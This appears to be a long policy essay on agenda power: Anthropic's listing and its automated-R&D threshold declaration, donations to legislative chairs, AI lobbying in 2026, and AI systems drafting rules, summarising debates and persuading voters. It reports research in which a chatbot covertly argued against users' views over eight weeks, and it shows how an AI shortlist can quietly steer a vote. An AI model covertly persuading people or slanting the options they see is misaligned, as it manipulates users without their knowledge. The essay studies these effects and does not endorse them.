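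Shareholders of listed companies can put some questions to a vote. Under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, someone who had held $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, could place a proposal on the annual meeting ballot. An investor who bought $25,000 of Anthropic stock at the listing would have to wait until November 2027 to submit one. Companies can exclude proposals about "ordinary business," which might include the timing of a release, and most proposals only advise the board even if they pass. In October 2025, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that companies incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic is, might be able to exclude advisory proposals altogether.

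At other companies, shareholder proposals about AI have drawn support but not passed. In 2024, one asking Apple to report on its use of AI received more than a third of the votes. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes, so no proposal about Google DeepMind can pass if both oppose it.

The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A 2% stake in Anthropic would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even so, judges usually defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a shareholder could also sue because the company had been too cautious.

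A listed company also risks penalties if it misleads investors, which gives it a reason to disclose bad news. Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the policy, Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power had been multiplying a model's effective computing power by 9 every year, they would now have to multiply it by about 81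 every year.

GovAI, a research group on AI governance, analyzed the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and called its threshold for runaway self-improvement a very high bar. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that a steady overall pace of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. That is a reasonable reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but the executives who decide whether the company has met it also propose how to define it.

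In May, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence (METR, 2026). In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2 and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

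The numerical gap is tiny, but it falls at the policy's threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In METR's wider assessment, most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

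Events then moved quickly.

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | METR published its assessment |
| 9 | Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |
| 19 | Its shares began trading |

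*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the first covers only Mythos 5.2, while the second also covers the progress the company expects from later models. METR's report may have hastened the second statement. But an earlier version of the same filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, so Anthropic may have been about to announce it anyway.

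The declaration didn't stop any work. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyze all its critical AI development, take on ambitious security projects and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. It has to delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds. The outside review may come too late to affect a decision, because reviewers can receive a report up to a week after the board and Trust do, and then have 30 days to comment.

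### Do insiders know the risks best?

Executives can fairly argue that nobody else knows enough to decide. Their staff see unreleased models, failed experiments and training data, while directors meet occasionally and may have little technical background. In 2023, OpenAI's directors knew too little to make a convincing public case for their decision. Outside evaluators also depend on the company for information. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

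The same people choose what to test and write up the results, so directors may not see what the tests found. Suppose that, before testing, a new model is equally likely to have a 5%, 20% or 40% chance of causing a serious accident. Executives learn the true figure and would release the model at 5% or 20%. The directors would accept up to 15%, but they see only a recommendation. If executives recommend release, the directors know that the risk is either 5% or 20%, which averages 12.5%, so they approve. They therefore sometimes approve a 20% risk that they would have rejected if they had seen the results.

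If the directors would accept a risk of no more than 10%, they would reject every recommendation, even for a model with a 5% risk, because they couldn't tell it apart from the riskier one. Executives whose model had a 5% risk would then benefit from letting an outsider confirm the figure. Insiders' expertise is therefore a good reason to have them do the analysis, but not to keep it from everyone else.

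Anthropic has moved some way toward outside checking. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, though the company redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR controlled its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. METR spent months on the work and saw internal training data, but it did not try the unreleased models itself.

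METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company explained that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's explanation is plausible, and publishing methods for faster AI research could be dangerous. But the explanation is also convenient for the company, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material would have embarrassed it.

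These redactions kept evidence from the public but may not have kept it from the board. Anthropic's policy requires executives to give directors and trustees the underlying report and the internal criticism of it. They must also show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to see it. The Anthropic case is therefore good evidence that a company can control what outsiders learn about its thresholds. OpenAI in 2023 is still better evidence that executives can keep information from a board, because a director there found out what the safety board had approved only by asking for the documents.

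## How do companies and governments influence agenda setters?

Someone who wants to stop a bill can try to win enough votes to defeat it, or persuade one person to keep it from coming to a vote. Suppose the five-member body is about to replace a default of 0, meaning no limits, with its median of 5. Four members prefer 5 to 0, so a company that wants no limits has to win over two of them. If a chair can block the bill, the company has to persuade only the chair. Blocking the bill also leaves no recorded vote for the company's critics to cite.

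### Which legislators attract money?

Researchers who study the influence of donations usually compare them with roll-call votes, and usually find little effect. A 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found that in three out of four cases, donations had no significant effect on votes or seemed to reduce support for what the donor wanted. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies, 2017) examined whether companies were paying for help before the vote.

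Alexander Fouirnaies collected 45,639 observations, each covering one legislator in one session, from all 99 US state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2012. Because leaders may attract more money simply by being better fundraisers, he compared industry donations to the same legislator before and after a promotion, then subtracted the change in donations to other legislators in the chamber. This method assumes that, without the promotion, donations to that legislator would have followed the same trend as donations to the others.

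The average legislator received 1.34% of the industry money given in a chamber. Becoming a party leader added 0.87 percentage points to a legislator's share, and becoming a committee chair added 0.17. Fouirnaies estimates that the dollar amount rose by almost 40% for party leaders and about 20% for committee chairs.

Procedural power attracted the most money. Speakers and other presiding officers gained 1.75 points on average. Speakers' formal powers can include picking committee chairs and deciding which committee gets a bill. Speakers gained about 1.4 points in the chambers that gave them the least formal power and 2.6 in those that gave them the most. Chambers don't assign these powers at random, so other differences between states may explain part of that gap. Chairs of rules and tax committees also gained, while chairs of agriculture and education committees saw no significant rise in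 their overall share.

Donors were mostly interested in chairs who could affect their own business. When a legislator became chair of the committee overseeing an industry, her share of that industry's donations rose by 0.94 points. Insurers, which states regulate heavily, responded strongly to new leaders and chairs, while defense companies, which depend on the federal government, barely responded.

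*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2016) found that joining a committee raised a legislator's donations from the industries it oversees by about 25%. Gaining the power to appoint committee members raised donations from interest groups as a whole by roughly twice as much. A seat on a rules committee also clearly increased donations, but a seat on a budget or tax committee hardly did.

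Leaders who appoint committees usually have other powers too, so it is hard to isolate the value of the appointment power. Fouirnaies and Hall looked for leaders who gained or lost that power while keeping the same post, and found only 17. Donations to those leaders moved in the expected direction, but with so few cases the result could easily be due to chance. In states with term limits, donors stopped favoring the people who make appointments but continued to favor committee members, which would make sense if donors have to wait years to benefit from influence over appointments.

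The pattern in the US Congress is similar. Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, measured members' influence by how far their own bills got, how much money they raised, and how much lobbyists who had once worked for them could earn. A seat on an important committee made little difference, but becoming a chair increased their influence significantly.

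*The power of committee chairs* describes an earlier study that shows why it is important to follow the same person over time. Senators on the Appropriations Committee secured twice as much earmarked spending as other senators, but senators who were about to join the committee were already securing just as much, which suggests that membership did not cause the difference. Chairs of its subcommittees, however, did get more money for their constituents after taking the post.

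Measuring a chair's power by the progress of the chair's own bills probably understates it, because that measure leaves out the bills the chair blocks. A company might value the blocking most.

### Why donations don't prove that laws changed

Donations are useful evidence of who has influence because donors don't want to waste money on the wrong person, so they have a reason to find out. In *Understanding the Power of Majority-Party Leaders and Their Parties* (2015), Fouirnaies and Hall preferred this evidence to surveys of legislators, who may not see what happens behind the scenes or may not want to discuss it. Donations also avoid the problem Krehbiel raised about roll rates, because they don't depend on which bills reached a vote.

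Donations show how much power donors expect a politician to have, and donors can be mistaken. Berry and Fowler found that donors often give more to members of Congress shortly before those members become committee chairs. Donors may also give because a leader asks more often or because they are afraid to refuse.

Fouirnaies found that the extra money going to party leaders almost tripled between the late 1990s and early 2010s. Leaders may have become more powerful, or parties may have started choosing better fundraisers. He checked donations made between an election and the start of the next session, when few legislators are raising money, and concluded that better fundraising couldn't be the whole explanation. But the estimate in his table is barely larger than its standard error, so it doesn't settle the question.

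There is better evidence that donations buy access than that they change policy. In a field experiment that Fouirnaies and Hall cite, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that members of Congress were more likely to meet people from an interest group if they knew those people were donors. A meeting may not change a bill, though, and Fouirnaies and Hall acknowledge that the direct effects of donations on policy are very difficult to establish. They also report that roughly 95% of publicly traded US firms have never given to a campaign, which would be strange if donations reliably bought valuable laws. Some of those firms may hire lobbyists or rely on trade associations instead.

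Fouirnaies argues that studies of floor votes will miss chairs' favors to donors if the chairs block bills before they reach a vote. He is right, but his data cover donations, not bills, so they can't show whether chairs do this. A better test would check whether, after a state relaxed its limits on corporate donations, its chairs became more likely to block bills that companies opposed. He did find that allowing unlimited corporate donations raised the share of industry money going to leaders and chairs by 13 percentage points. The people who decide whether a bill to limit donations gets a vote therefore have the most to lose from it.

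### How AI companies shape what officials consider

These studies end before governments began to regulate advanced AI. The main research on AI companies' influence relies on interviews. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, persuading a government to adopt a good policy isn't capture, and neither is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one.

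In 15 of 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way the AI industry influences US policy. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in ten, and donations and gifts in only four. Agenda-setting here means emphasizing some problems over others and framing them in ways that suit the industry. This is broader than agenda control, but it may affect which bills a committee chair thinks are worth a hearing.

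According to the experts, companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They also steer discussions toward technical details, where officials struggle to argue with them and civil society groups may have trouble taking part. Companies publish their own safety practices too, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which can become the starting point for a law. One expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's private AI forums, though that may be a coincidence.

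The interviews are better evidence of experts' concerns than of how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience and partly through referrals, and four of the 17 interviews were with people at European or British organizations. They didn't contact anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. They also showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence that included agenda-setting, which may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy.

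The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and some of the answers are now out of date. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought companies didn't yet have this goal because developers hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, because by late 2026 Anthropic had held the largest stock market listing on record.

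### What the industry spent in 2026

Lobbying on AI was already growing fast before the interviews. The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That same year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Companies have since lobbied over chip exports and prepared ballot measures, but their most visible spending in 2026 was on elections.

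AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes the $79 million total from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
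|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for other work can free up other money for campaigns.

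Leading the Future spent against Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress, who had co-written an AI law, the RAISE Act, and could have proposed more in Washington. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but his supporters had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so its money may not have caused his defeat. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

The campaign against Bores could still discourage other legislators from proposing AI bills. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A legislator who drops an idea for fear of attack ads leaves no record, like the silent professor Bachrach and Baratz described. The number of ambitious AI bills in Congress this fall suggests that the effect has been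 limited so far.

The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested ones. Observers told him this was because the industry had realized how unpopular it was. But spending on safe seats also makes sense for donors who want access, since the winners are likely to stay in office and may eventually chair a committee. The committee assignments of the candidates they backed would help show which explanation is right. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

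### A company that proposes its own rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026, outlines a federal law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of development. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

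David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks had already argued in September that safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated."

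Sacks's charge draws on the economist George Stigler's theory that established companies support costly rules because newcomers can't afford them. There is some reason to suspect this of Anthropic, which already has evaluators working inside the company. A law requiring them would add more new costs for its rivals than for Anthropic. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

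The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how Congress wrote it. Suppose Anthropic reaches some level of capability in January and a rival reaches it in April. If each has to wait 90 days, Anthropic can proceed in April and the rival in July, so Anthropic keeps its three-month lead. If only the leading company has to wait, the rival catches up.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has argued for regulation for years and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he acknowledged that this advocacy gets the company accused of regulatory capture. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, welcomed the essay, which would be odd if the plan mainly helped Anthropic. The plan could still help all the leading companies against smaller ones. A company could also want a law like this for an innocent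 reason, because it would slow down careless rivals too.

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors officials' ties to business, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to benefit the industry. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture to serve themselves, and officials who invest in those companies could do the same. Sacks could still be right about Amodei's plan even if he would profit from defeating it, and Amodei could likewise be right about the risks.

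This is not yet capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, because Congress hasn't passed the plan. Amodei can't introduce a bill himself, so his outline will matter most if a committee chair uses it as the starting text. Members would then debate how to slow AI development, and anyone who wanted a pause would have to add it by amendment.

### How to tell capture from expertise

AI companies can legitimately influence a legislature by sharing what they know about their own models. Suppose a company shows the five-member body that a limit of 5 wouldn't prevent accidents, and Member 5, the median voter, now prefers 6. The law gets stricter because of what that member learned. If a lobbyist instead persuades the chair to propose only a limit of 2 under a closed rule, the law changes even though no member has changed their opinion.

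A company can also change people's minds by misleading them, so a change of mind doesn't prove that the company's advice was honest. Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish honest advice from misleading advice.

| Question | Points to expertise | Points to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the company's evidence? | Critics and rivals can test it | Only the company can see it |
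| Does the company want the same thing in private? | Its lobbyists support the public position | Its lobbyists ask for exemptions or weaker wording |
| Who bears the cost? | The company has to change its own behavior | Mostly competitors or the public |
| What else did legislators consider? | Proposals from people the company doesn't fund | Only versions of the company's draft |

This evidence gives mixed support to the case against Amodei's plan. Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's claim that AI research is speeding up, because the company redacted much of METR's evidence. The waiting period would probably be some burden to Anthropic, while the requirement for evaluators would be only a small one. Congress also has competing proposals, including one to ban superintelligence. What Anthropic's lobbyists say in private is unknown, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support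 AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

None of these answers is conclusive alone. A rule that hurts a company's competitors may still be right if those competitors are careless.

### Can a government capture the agenda?

Government officials can put their own interests ahead of the public's and can use contracts and security powers to influence what companies are willing to propose. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises this possibility. Wei and colleagues leave it out because they treat capture as something that companies do to governments.

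Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Such a designation can keep a supplier's products out of military work.

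The government's best argument is that decisions about how the military operates belong to the president and Congress, whom voters elect, rather than to an unelected company like Anthropic. The Pentagon also argued that a supplier able to influence its models after selling them is a security risk, since it might interfere when the military depends on them. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views. Amodei had also argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, a subject on which his company does have expertise.

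The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the security argument. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

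Both rulings can stand because the two designations rest on different laws. Both courts may also be right about the facts, since officials can want to punish a supplier that poses a real risk. If security was the main reason, the government made a purchasing decision within its authority. If the main reason was retaliation, officials used a public power to silence a critic, which fits the broader meaning of capture.

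The Pentagon could have objected to Anthropic's terms and bought from another company. It went further by designating Anthropic a risk, which showed other suppliers that they could lose business by asking for limits. If they stop asking, officials will never have to reject a proposal for limits. Congress could vote on which military uses of AI to allow, but its members had no vote in this dispute because it was over a contract.

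The case is also relevant to Amodei's plan, which would let the government block risky training. Officials could use that power against a dangerous model or a company that had annoyed them. A company could challenge the decision in court, as Anthropic did, but a lawsuit can easily last longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei thinks is enough to make a difference.

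## Can AI systems shape what people vote on?

Officials and their staff now use AI systems for some agenda-setting work, such as writing first drafts and sorting public comments. An AI system can therefore affect what people vote on without any formal right to propose a law. It can draft, summarize or shortlist the options, or persuade the people who decide.

| What the system does | Agenda power involved | What humans still choose |
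|---|---|---|
| Drafts the options | Proposal power | Whether to accept, change or reject the draft |
| Summarizes, ranks or shortlists | Gatekeeping, and sometimes the order of votes | Among the options that reach them |
| Persuades | None directly, since it changes ideal points | Everything, though their opinions may have changed |

### Drafting laws and regulations

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters and submitted it unchanged. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed ChatGPT's role only afterwards. His colleagues could read every word before voting, so the choice was still theirs, though they might have read more carefully if they had known.

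The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan in April 2025. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a database that would combine laws with court judgments and track how laws affect society, so that AI could suggest changes. The system would propose amendments regularly, according to The Decoder, and a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would manage the process. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* gives a target of making laws up to 70% faster. These plans and targets are weak evidence of what the system has drafted so far. The law firm BSA Law describes the program as smart legislation with human oversight. But if officials mostly consider the amendments the system suggests, it will influence which laws they reopen.

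The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Staff would do the rest, which one employee took to mean proofreading. In the presenter's demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and told colleagues, "We want good enough." One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published.

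Proofreading is a weak check on proposal power, because someone correcting sentences may never ask which alternatives the draft left out. The department also has fewer people to check drafts, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office.

Other agencies use AI at an earlier stage. The Treasury has reported a tool that can both draft documents and identify regulations to rescind, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Identifying regulations may matter more than drafting because it affects which rules come up for a decision.

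Provisions in a first draft tend to survive into the final version. US agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final rule. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, traced individual provisions through 6,954 of these proceedings between 2016 and 2026. By their counts, about half of the proposed provisions survived unchanged, another 8% survived with changes, and agencies dropped the rest. People presumably wrote most of those drafts, so the figures show the advantage of writing the first draft, whether a person or an AI system writes it.

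Nobody can yet make the same count for AI drafts. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, says agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and AI-written text can pass undetected (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But without a duty to disclose AI drafting, people who want to challenge such a rule may not know they have a case.

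### The Habermas Machine and its successors

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the "Habermas Machine," a system that writes statements meant to express what a group has in common. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasized discussion as a route to agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

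1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank them.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and selects the statements that do best.
5. People rank the selected statements and write critiques of the winner, and the system repeats the process with the critiques included.

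Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The simulated election contributed most to these results. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more than their proportional weight.

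In agenda terms, the system has proposal power and acts as a gatekeeper. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), people rank only the top four statements, so if the system drafts 32, they never see the other 28. If it predicts one person's preferences badly, it may discard the statement that person would have liked best. The critiques give people something like a right to amend, but the system controls how they are used.

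The simulated election also matters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested having a GPT model simply pick a statement from a list of 20 or 100. A formal voting rule found common ground better than the model did, and giving the model the voters' rankings or descriptions of the voters made its choices slightly worse.

Some researchers want to automate the participants' side too. People still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, which limits how many take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. The public may not welcome this. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though they weren't judging any AI output.

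### What summaries leave out

An official who reads a summary still makes the decision, but a point missing from the summary is unlikely to affect it. Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven US agencies report using AI to help analyze public comments.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarize Americans' opinions. In one part, 1,000 people gave their views on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. An automated judge, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's view. For people who thought they disagreed with most Americans, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The tariff gap is modest, but about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models.

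Speaking order can matter too. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to neglect people who spoke in the middle, although GPT-5 showed little of this bias. It helped to summarize each speech separately, then group the points by theme before combining them. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. A chair who knew about this bias could put an opponent's speech in the middle of the debate to make the summary more likely to neglect it. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because its summaries didn't have to credit points to particular speakers.

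Agencies might also ask a model to predict how the public will react to a rule. Spangher and colleagues had models comment on proposals from 558 proceedings and compared their comments with people's. Only 5.1% of the models' points opposed a proposal, compared with 30.4% of the points people made. When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labor unions. An agency that relied on such a forecast would expect too little opposition, especially from workers. Agreement was much more even across groups for GPT-5 (68% with industry and 61% with labor) than for the older GPT-4o mini (68% with government and 38% with labor), so newer models may do better.

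### A fair vote on an unfair shortlist

Suppose the five-member body has ten draft laws, numbered 1 to 10 by strictness. Draft 5 would beat any other draft in a majority vote. The members have time to consider only three, so they ask an AI assistant for a shortlist. They then vote on each pair, and the draft that beats the other two becomes law.

| Shortlist | Who votes for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
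| 2, 5, 8 | Members 5, 7 and 9 against draft 2; Members 1, 3 and 5 against draft 8 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 7 | Members 5, 7 and 9 in both votes | 7 |
| 3, 8, 10 | Members 1, 3 and 5 in both votes | 3 |

The assistant can move the law by four points even though everyone votes freely and the count is correct. The slant is also easy to miss. The list of 1, 2 and 7 contains two lenient drafts and one strict one, but it produces a strict law because both lenient drafts are too far from Member 5's ideal point.

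The assistant can do this without bad intentions. Of the 120 possible shortlists, 84 leave out draft 5, and 35 of those also leave out drafts 4 and 6, so the result is at least two points from the median. If any member could add a draft from the full list, draft 5 would win, but someone would have to know it was there.

### Has anyone tested this on real groups?

Very few studies directly test whether an AI system's choice or ordering of options changes what a group decides. A good test would give similar groups different shortlists that an AI system drew from the same full list, then compare the groups' decisions. The results from the laboratory committees and the flying club give reason to expect an effect, but people, not AI systems, designed those agendas.

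Among recent experiments, Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, come closest to testing this. They gave 281 groups a decision with one best answer. The majority chose that answer in 31% of groups without a facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with an AI facilitator. These differences are small enough to be chance. However, facilitating a discussion is different from choosing the options, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, with only about 70 groups per condition if they were evenly divided.

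Other work shows that AI assistants make choices that could matter to a group, but doesn't test whether those choices do matter. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) asked three models to recommend one of five options to two people who had rated them all. In one case, option C received ratings of 1 and 9, and option D received 4 and 4. C has the higher total, while D leaves the less satisfied person better off. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

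Either answer is reasonable, but choosing between them is a judgment about fairness that the two people might want to make themselves. When the people didn't say who should decide, the models chose for them in 93% to 98% of such conflicts. When they said they wanted to decide, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked them to choose. So people can keep this decision by asking for it, at least in simple cases with two people and numerical ratings.

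### Persuading the people who decide

Persuading Member 5 is enough to move the law, even without any control over the agenda. The evidence on how well AI can persuade people seems contradictory at first.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Some discussed a British policy issue by text with an AI system, and others with a human who was trying to persuade them. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues and been paid to research them. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised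 them by about 7 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which ones were false.

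In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

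Both studies can be right, because a chatbot may persuade well in long conversations but seldom have them. Forty percent of the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to prompt more talk about the economy. Those who did typically got a few sentences in a conversation about something else. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

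Timing probably explains some of the gap as well. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But timing can't explain all of the gap, because even among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one.

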